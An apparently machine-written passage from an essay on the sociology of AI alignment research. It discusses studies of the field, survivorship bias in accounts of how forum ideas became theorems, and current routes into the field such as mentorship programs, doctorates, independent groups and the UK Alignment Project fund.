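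Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,780 papers on AI safety with 1,775 on AI ethics. They took the ethics papers from two established conferences. Safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they combined an earlier collection of papers with work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. They noted that new safety research often appears first in preprints and blog posts. They mainly measured engagement between the two fields, and 95.4% of the papers they classified did not engage substantially with the other field or with the tensions between the two.

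*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes qualitatively how web forums and career advice help sustain a research community in which recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. This makes it more plausible that the people who carried ideas between groups influenced which ideas were formalized, but it does not show which would have failed without these people.

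None of these three studies directly tests how far people explain which ideas were formalized. A direct test would follow a large set of forum ideas from their first posts, including those that nobody took to a university, and record who worked on each and what resulted. It would also need a comparison group of similar students who had no contact with MIRI or the forums.

The surviving accounts are a biased sample. Turner and Carey finished their doctorates and then wrote about what they had learned. Students who gave up on an alignment thesis seldom publish a retrospective, and failed definitions seldom become papers. If twenty students had each spent a year trying to formalize coherent extrapolated volition before changing topics, the published record might look the same as if nobody had tried.

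Starting from successful theorems and looking for the personal connections behind them adds to the bias. In a small field, almost every successful researcher will have met someone from MIRI or posted on LessWrong, but so will many unsuccessful ones. The connections can explain success only if they were more common among successful researchers than unsuccessful ones.

### Routes in 2025 and 2026

Mentorship programs now bring many newcomers into the field without requiring a doctorate in alignment. One such program, MATS, pairs early-career researchers with experienced mentors. Transformer reported that applications to MATS had risen about twentyfold in three years and that it was nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. Academic interest has also grown. Interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra told Transformer that safety had become a "super, super hot topic" and that universities had no shortage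 of students.

One reason to avoid a university is that academic publishing is slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in AI. Companies also have more computing power and can pay much more. At OpenAI, the median technical salary is about five times a doctoral stipend. Mathematicians have less need for access to large models, so a doctorate remains more practical for theory than for experiments on the newest systems.

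Some theorists now use the doctorate as training and turn to alignment afterwards. In *My thesis (Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology) explained*, a researcher on the mathematics of forecasting recalls rushing to graduate in seven semesters to work on alignment. Theorists can work outside a university at Christiano's Alignment Research Center, which Jacob Hilton now runs.

New groups can also recruit through personal contacts. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who recently chose members for a new team called Dovetail, told Transformer that it was much easier to take someone familiar than to assess a stranger from the internet. A doctorate can help a stranger by showing that other experts have examined their work. Newcomers with neither a doctorate nor a contact may have to prove themselves on a forum or in a mentorship program.

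The UK government's AI Security Institute took a different approach in July 2025 when it launched the Alignment Project, an international fund of more than £15 million. The project invites specialists in established fields, including complexity theory, game theory and learning theory, to apply their methods to alignment, rather than relying on people from the forums to learn the mathematics. Applicants do not need to have come through MIRI or LessWrong, and many already have a doctorate in another subject.
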